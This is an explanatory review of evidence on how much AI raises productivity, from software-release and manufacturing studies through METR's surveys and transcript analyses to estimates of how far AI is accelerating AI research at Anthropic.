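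Part of the measured increase may also come from people adopting tools when they were about to get busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. Both results are well below the increase measured for agents.

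More of the gain is lost between the release of software and its use. Demirer and colleagues tracked four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, up to May 2026. Releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take longer to discover them.

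The gain appears even smaller among programmers in general. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The two figures are compatible because much of the AI's code replaces code that people would otherwise have written.

### Losses before gains in manufacturing

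Factories have more to rearrange than software teams. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey US manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. The AI they studied came before chatbots and made predictions or recommendations, for example by spotting defects in photographs of finished products.

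At first, an increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including labour and machinery). Because the businesses had chosen to adopt AI, one might have expected a positive association.

McElheran and colleagues estimated the causal effect of AI use by comparing plants that a lack of AI expertise had kept from adopting it with plants that didn't face this barrier. The comparison implied that AI use lowered productivity by roughly 44%. This estimate assumes that, after adjusting for management practices, employees' education and other traits, the barrier is related to productivity only through AI use.

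The 44% is a local average treatment effect, so it covers only plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise. McElheran and colleagues therefore don't apply it to plants that would have adopted either way. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe these plants as digitally advanced businesses that could use AI in narrow activities already built around data and algorithms. Such plants may gain early, while the next ones to adopt lose heavily. A forecast for later adopters based on the advanced plants' results would then predict gains instead of losses.

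"Productivity J-curve" is economists' term for a fall in productivity followed by a rise. One explanation for the fall is that firms spend money and staff time on reorganisation that official statistics don't count as output. McElheran and colleagues found that much of the loss came from real disruption. Plants using AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked.

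A loss at one plant does not necessarily mean a loss for the whole company. In firms with several plants, those without AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the firm used it. Like the 44% estimate, this one depends on the comparison based on barriers to adoption, and the paper is marked as preliminary. Still, the result suggests that studying only the plants that install AI can miss benefits elsewhere in the company.

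Early adopters that survived grew faster later on. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, more AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%.

Average growth among surviving plants leaves out the plants that closed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt AI. If 100 equally large plants adopt AI, 10 close and the other 90 grow by 5%, the survivors' average growth is 5%, but the total output of the original 100 falls by 5.5%. McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each business adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't determine how long the dip lasts or whether later gains make up for it.

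### What firms report

Imas summarises a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had an effect of any size on their operating profit. That share doesn't show how large the effects were. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity when most firms in an industry use the same tools, because competition can force firms that produce more per hour to pass the savings on to customers.

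Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger effect in data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. They estimated that AI adoption raised labour productivity by an average of 4%, after using comparable American firms to correct for selection. An executive could easily miss an effect of that size among changes in prices and demand. Firms that spent more on training or on software and data gained more, which fits the Danish and Copilot findings that a tool's results depend on the workplace.

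### Newer tools and longer experience

The Danish and Copilot data end in late 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and most firm surveys cover similar or earlier years. The small effects could therefore be due to weak tools and inexperienced users.

Demirer and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Newer tools led to more finished software, with supervised agents raising releases twice as much as autocomplete had, and commits three times as much. But a smaller share of the gain in commits carried through to releases. The percentage increase in releases was 28% as large as the increase in commits with autocomplete, and only 19% as large with supervised agents. This drop is less certain than the rise in releases because the release estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for autocomplete and 15% to 25% for supervised agents.

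The same data suggest that better models increase the gains more than individual practice does. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The effect of autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, did not grow with use. In Denmark, people who were already using ChatGPT in 2023 had no detectable gain in earnings by the end of 2024 either.

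None of this tests whether organisations learn over several years, as the J-curve would require. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for about 30 weeks. Their activity data end in March 2026, so later models could have larger effects.

National statistics give some support to the idea that AI is now raising productivity. US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, according to a February 2026 article by Brynjolfsson that Imas summarises. Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical that AI was affecting the figures, now thinks it may be contributing, and Imas has also changed his view. But national figures can't separate AI from other causes of growth. The extra 1.3 percentage points in 2025 are about as large as the total time saving that Bick and colleagues had estimated across all American workers. To explain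 the whole acceleration, AI would have had to save about that much time again in a single year, and workers would have had to turn nearly all of it into output.

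## Self-reported gains from heavy users

In late 2024, Danish chatbot users reported that the tools saved them 3% of their working hours. In early 2026, the median respondent to a METR survey of technical workers reported being three times as fast with AI, which is equivalent to doing the same work in 67% less time. The technical workers had newer tools and used them more, but the surveys also asked different questions, one about hours saved and the other about speed.

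### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and using AI to program for 19 months, and half regularly used Claude Code. METR recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's contacts, and some METR staff took part. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200.

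Survey respondents answered one question about speed uplift, which is how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and their median answer was 3x. They answered three more about value uplift, which is how much more valuable their total output is with AI, judged by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For these, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers for value uplift were between 1.4x and 2x.

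If a month's work with AI would have taken somebody two months without it, they would presumably have produced half the value in one month without AI. The questions about months and fractions should therefore give matching answers, but METR found a meaningful gap between them. This suggests that wording can change the result even when the meaning hardly changes.

Respondents gave a median value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast a median of 2.5x for March 2027. They estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later. In METR's first developer trial, held around March 2025, other programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

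People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups reported larger value gains. If such people are more likely to answer, the median is too high for technical workers as a whole. For example, if a tenth of the engineers METR emails are heavy users, and 11% of them reply but only 1% of the others do, the response rate is 2% and heavy users send 55% of the replies. METR has no data on the people who did not answer. Sceptics with strong views may also have been especially likely to reply.

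METR also examined the seven respondents who answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and did not find a convincing case of a tenfold gain in value. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Answers this high from seven of 349 respondents could raise the average considerably but would have little effect on the median.

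### Why speed and value come apart

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. With AI, 39 of those hours go to core work, done 1.25 times as fast, which would have taken 48.75 hours by hand. The other hour produces a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only as much as two hours of unassisted core work. The two uplifts are

speed uplift = (48.75 + 20) / 40 = 1.72

value uplift = (48.75 + 2) / 40 = 1.27.

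The engineer was right to make the dashboard, because another hour of core work with AI would have been worth only 1.25 unassisted hours. But nobody would have spent 20 hours making it by hand. Without the dashboard, both uplifts would be 1.25x, so the one hour a week spent on it accounts for the whole difference between them.

METR (2026) calls jobs like this "Cadillac tasks", meaning low-value work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. It distinguishes the tasks a person would do without AI (old tasks) from those the same person chooses when AI is available (new tasks). If t⁰ and t¹ are the hours that each task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ are the amounts of each task done before and after AI arrives, then

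uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. The uplift on old tasks understates it by ignoring the benefit of moving to work that AI has sped up, while the uplift on new tasks overstates it by counting the full time needed to do work by hand that nobody would have done that way. In the dashboard example, the uplift is 1.25x on old tasks, 1.27x in value and 1.72x on new tasks. Somebody who looks back at last week and estimates how long the work would have taken without AI is estimating the uplift on new tasks.

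The range widens as AI makes some tasks much faster. In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends half the day on documents and half on code changes, and AI makes the code changes five times as fast. The uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. This engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast while producing only a little over twice the value. The gap between speed and value in METR's survey therefore doesn't show that respondents were wrong about either. METR had expected a larger gap.

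The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. Someone who gives an agent the wrong jobs, or who is still experimenting with it, could get less uplift on new tasks than on old ones.

### Estimates from coding transcripts

Survey answers rely on memory, but coding agents save transcripts that can be studied instead. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. It counted time in parallel sessions only once.

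The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest result ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may raise the result, but seven people are too few to establish that. The analysis also can't show whether the additional tasks were worth doing.

The author treats each person's figure as a "soft upper bound" on their gain in productivity, for several reasons:

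- **Extra tasks.** One staff member reviewed eight code changes and would not have made about three and a half of them without AI. They accounted for 47% of the estimated unassisted time.
- **Generous estimates.** The author had 34 human estimates to compare with the model's, and in most cases the model's were longer. Staff also know their own projects better than the generic engineer the model had in mind.
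- **Missing work.** The transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has a total speed uplift of 2.5x.

The measured gain is only a soft upper bound on the total gain, because the transcripts also omit work done with other AI tools, which could have helped even more. The author thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. Several of them estimated their own gains on the same kind of work, and every answer was below the model's central estimate. Even if people overestimate their own gains, an automated judge may not correct that.

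Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work that language models judged would take an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch also calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or worked differently.

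The same difficulty arises when researchers extrapolate from AI transcripts to a whole economy. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that use of Claude would raise total productivity by about 17%. They calculated that people used it for 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times as fast (0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17). METR objects that the fivefold figure describes only the requests people sent to Claude. Someone who asks it to turn source material into a memo may save 80% of the time on that memo, but not on every memo they used to write.

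### Anthropic's staff surveys

Most of METR's respondents were from outside the frontier AI companies. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about their gains and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. The reported gain for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, came from a poll of 130 people on Slack.

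Anthropic says it asked technical staff about their productivity uplift from Mythos Preview "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few very large answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary average. For answers of 2, 2, 2 and 16, the ordinary average is 5.5, the geometric mean is 3.4 and the median is 2. Anthropic's figure is therefore not directly comparable with METR's medians.

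Anthropic reported the figure while arguing that the model had not dramatically accelerated AI progress, and did not publish the full question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things staff could have meant. They might have estimated how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is the uplift on new tasks. Or they might have imagined the company with four times as many people and no AI. The most demanding interpretation is that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of 4x in this last sense very unlikely, and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x instead.

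METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were estimating the uplift on new tasks, which they would not have done without AI. Such tasks alone would probably not explain the gap between 4x and 1.55x. An uplift of 4x means that each hour worked produces what would take four hours unassisted, and 61% of that work would have to be worthless to bring the uplift down to 1.55x. In an internal Anthropic survey cited by METR, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Removing 27% of the four hours leaves 2.9x, and removing 47%, the share for the METR staff member, leaves 2.1x. Both calculations are only a rough guide, because they treat the extra work as worthless when it has some value, and they apply shares from other models or people to the Mythos poll. If the guess of 1.55x is about right, staff must also have overestimated their speed or left out the parts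 of their job that AI doesn't help with.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic checked these claims, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a human had specified.

An AI company's staff are the right people to ask about gains at that company, but they are unusual users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex use is nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven outside it. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. This shows how quickly use can grow at such a company, but the amount of text is a poor measure of the research's value.

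### Scientists who applied for access

OpenAI also studies users outside the company. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gives researchers free access. On average, the 251 participants who were surveyed estimated that doing the same amount of work equally well would take them 1.9 times as long without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that these people had applied for expanded access and then opted into a survey about AI. Both steps probably favoured people who find AI useful.

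The estimates varied by activity, from 2.83x for research software to 1.35x for research management, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The 1.9x figure is an average across eight activities, so a scientist who writes little code may gain much less. At these rates, someone who spends 5 hours a week on software and 35 on management would need about 61 hours to do the same work without AI, an uplift of 1.5x.

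Respondents most often mentioned the time needed to check and correct AI output as a difficulty, at 45%. Someone who forgets to count that time will overestimate the gain. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, reports a much smaller gain, measured in hours. The more than 600 scientists surveyed reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, whereas a 1.9x uplift over a whole 40-hour week would mean saving 36. The two surveys reached different scientists with different tools, and OpenAI's respondents may not have been thinking of their whole week. Still, the fivefold difference suggests that a multiplier can't be reliably converted into hours saved,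 or the reverse, without knowing which work respondents had in mind.

### What better questions can fix

A survey's result can differ from the gain in the target population for three reasons. The people who answer may gain more or less from AI than those who don't answer. They may misjudge their own speed. They may also count tasks they would not have done without AI.

Suppose the average value uplift among all engineers at a company is 1.1x. Those who answer a survey resemble the engineer with the dashboard, with a value uplift of 1.27x and a speed uplift of 1.72x. They overestimate their speed and report 2.5x. The reported figure is too high by a factor of

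2.5 / 1.1 = (1.27 / 1.1) × (1.72 / 1.27) × (2.5 / 1.72) ≈ 1.15 × 1.35 × 1.45.

The factor of 1.15 comes from who answered, the factor of 1.35 from counting extra tasks, and the factor of 1.45 from misjudged speed. Asking about value would remove the factor of 1.35. But if people misjudged value as much as they misjudged speed, they would still report about 1.85x, far above the true average of 1.1x.

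Better question wording reduces the counting error more than other errors, so METR recommends asking about value. But value is harder to estimate than speed, because nothing measures the value of a month's work the way a stopwatch measures the time a task took. METR acknowledges that its value questions are harder for respondents to think about, so worse guesses may offset some of the accuracy gained by ignoring extra tasks.

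Careful questioning can reduce misjudgement. In a separate Anthropic survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for the previous model. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more objectively. METR also asked respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit. It proposes making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

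Finding out how much people misjudge their gains requires measuring the same people's work, however well a survey question is worded. METR knows of only one study that has done this, its own trial in early 2025. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the surveys are also more recent and cover better tools, so the difference doesn't show how much people exaggerate.

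Selection bias depends on how respondents are recruited. A company could largely remove it from its own results by getting most of its technical staff to respond, but this wouldn't help with other companies. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than from an unbiased sample. METR's survey shows how hard it is to tell whether such respondents judge uplift more accurately. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial in which developers misjudged their speed, reported the lowest value gains of any group. They may have corrected their estimates, they may have overcorrected them, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

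## From measured productivity to the pace of AI research

To predict how fast AI will improve, forecasters have to convert a gain in staff productivity into a gain in the pace of research. They usually start with a coding gain, such as an increase in lines of code per person, and use it to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's effective output. They then use researcher uplift to estimate AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI research and development. Researcher uplift is smaller than the coding gain because researchers do more than write code, and AI R&D acceleration is smaller still because research also needs computing power.

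### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated the researcher uplift this figure would imply if each line were as useful as before. Kwa uses the most demanding definition of uplift, in which 2x is as good as having researchers do everything twice as fast.

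The simplest version of the model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output that needs more than one input:

Y = c^β × n^(1 − β).

Here Y is research output, c is the amount of code, n is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

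U = M^β.

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83x. The result depends heavily on β, as the same formula gives 1.87x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.29x if they spent 70%. Kwa uses 0.5 for simplicity and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### How far code can replace other work

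The formula also assumes that code can substitute for other work to a particular degree. Kwa tested this assumption with a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Demirer and colleagues had estimated for software on GitHub. When σ is close to 0, more code is nearly useless without more of the other work, and when σ is high, code can largely replace that work.

Suppose AI lets people write code g times as fast, and researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. Then

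U = [βg^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

When σ = 1, the general formula reduces to U = M^β, and g equals M. With M fixed at 8, σ determines both g and U.

| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding extremely fast, which leaves them many more hours for everything else. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount of code.

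The result is this stable partly because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), the value of M at which small changes in σ around 1 have no effect on U. With 4.4 times as much code, the same equations give 2.23x at σ = 0.5 and 1.97x at σ = 2, a wider range but still narrow compared with the effect of changing β.

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out low values of σ. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the time available for that work, so researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. To write eight times as much at σ = 0.3, they would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 would require coding about 270 times as fast. Their estimate is for public software projects and may not apply to AI research.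 But the conflict could also mean that Anthropic's staff write more code than their research needs, and Kwa's equations leave out that possibility.

### Reasons to discount the eightfold figure

AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 2.1x.

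Kwa doubts that the true correction is much larger than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth. However, researchers who produce code too fast to read it may let it grow even longer.

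Some of the extra code may also do little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR now use AI to make things they would never have coded by hand, such as a chart of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. One colleague redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write code with AI because it is fun, as some developers in METR's first trial seem to have done.

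AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which a mistake would be serious. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x, or between 1.84x and 2.08x after the correction for wordiness. But the model includes no help from AI outside coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

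Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2x was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, for an uplift of 1.6x. Rush was also more worried about which people the average covers. Anthropic divides by everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average rises if occasional contributors stop coding, even if nobody else writes more.

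### From researcher uplift to AI R&D acceleration

For the last step, Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

R&D speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

Researchers who can set up ten times as many experiments still have to run them on the company's chips, so faster researchers alone speed up R&D less than proportionally. Holding compute (the computing power available for research) fixed isolates the effect of AI assistance. An uplift of 2.83x then speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

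The result depends heavily on whose coding gain goes into the first step.

| Starting estimate | Coding gain | Researcher uplift | AI R&D acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code per person, spring 2026 | 8x | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| The same, corrected for wordiness | 4.4x | 2.10x | 1.50x |
| METR's returning developers, late 2025 | 1.22x | 1.10x | 1.06x |

The last row uses the second developer trial, in which METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, so they worked 1.22 times as fast (1/0.82). A company makes a year's progress in under 7 months at 1.77x and in just over 11 months at 1.06x.

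The estimate in the bottom row is uncertain. The trial's confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, which converts to an acceleration between 0.98x and 1.14x. The conversion may also discount the gain twice, because it counts only half of the gain even though METR timed whole tasks, including planning and testing. Without that discount, the result is 1.12x.

With β at 0.5, the two steps together raise the coding gain to the power of 0.275. An error in counting code therefore matters less than it would in a productivity study, since halving the amount of useful code lowers the final figure by only 17%. For the same reason, large accelerations require much larger coding gains. Doubling the pace of R&D takes a researcher uplift of 3.5x, which requires about 12 times as much useful code.

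Progress can speed up without AI assistance if compute grows faster. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by this formula multiplies research speed by 1.6 each year (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two.

### Extreme early adopters who are also the target

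Staff at frontier AI companies are among the most extreme early adopters of AI. But they are also the people whose productivity a forecast of AI progress needs to estimate, so their gain is the relevant one, even if it is far from typical.

Anthropic's code count also avoids the selection problem in METR's second trial, because employees cannot opt out of the count. METR's participants also lacked the unreleased models that AI companies' staff use. Both differences suggest that outside trials understate the effect inside those companies.

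The table exaggerates the difference between the two groups because its rows come from different dates. In late 2025, when METR was running its trial, Anthropic's code per person was only 2.5 times the old level. The same steps give an acceleration of 1.29x, or about 1.09x after the correction for wordiness, compared with 1.06x for METR's developers. The correction is too uncertain to show that the groups gained equally, but most of the gap between 1.77x and 1.06x may be due to the months between the two measurements, when the models improved and people used them more.

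A figure from Anthropic may not apply to OpenAI or Google either. Another company may have weaker internal models, older code or less compute per researcher. In Allcott's energy trials, results from ten early sites did not predict the results at later ones, and here we have data from only one company.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Counting code measures an input to research, but METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,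 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

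The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that changing the difficulty assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been slower than usual before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

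When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: the index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate of 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

Whether the acceleration is visible at all also depends on which models are in the sample. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump in the spring of 2026 with no lasting change in pace. Including the newer unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible, but outside forecasters usually have only the public models to work with.

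### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster rise in capability scores doesn't show that AI caused it, because a new training method can also speed up progress considerably, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because developers had begun to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models.

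METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in the pace of progress (from 1 to 1.9), which means it is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

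Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers had seen early signs that it might.

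Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose where the redactions mattered, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

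The result is also narrower than some accounts of it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's figure refers to scores on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track real-world ability. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, shares this reservation but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

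### What a doubling would require

The 1.7x acceleration and the 1.77x from Kwa's model measure different things, although the figures are close. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to the researcher uplift it would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

AI models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still adds one, algorithms must add three to double the total to four, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

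Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which gives 4x to 9x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the range is 3.5x to 7.4x. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so after several months of rapid progress labour would have to speed up even more. Cotra's final guess is about 10x, with a wide margin either way.

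In this example, 1.77x faster work on algorithms would raise total progress from 2 units to 2.77, or by a factor of 1.4, well short of the 1.7x that METR's figures imply. The gap may mean that researcher uplift grew a good deal between the spring and October, that AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guessed, or that benchmark scores rose faster than the underlying capabilities.

Anthropic staff's own estimates, taken at face value, support the first explanation. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the calculation's 10x. The agreement is weak confirmation, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation could easily be off by a factor of two.

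### Research without a checkable answer

Kwa's model assumes that AI helps only with code, and METR's index mostly covers tasks that a computer can mark. Choosing what to investigate is harder to measure and harder to train a model to do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

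METR's capability tests now cover both kinds of work. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In METR's original results, the time horizons of the best models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

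Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

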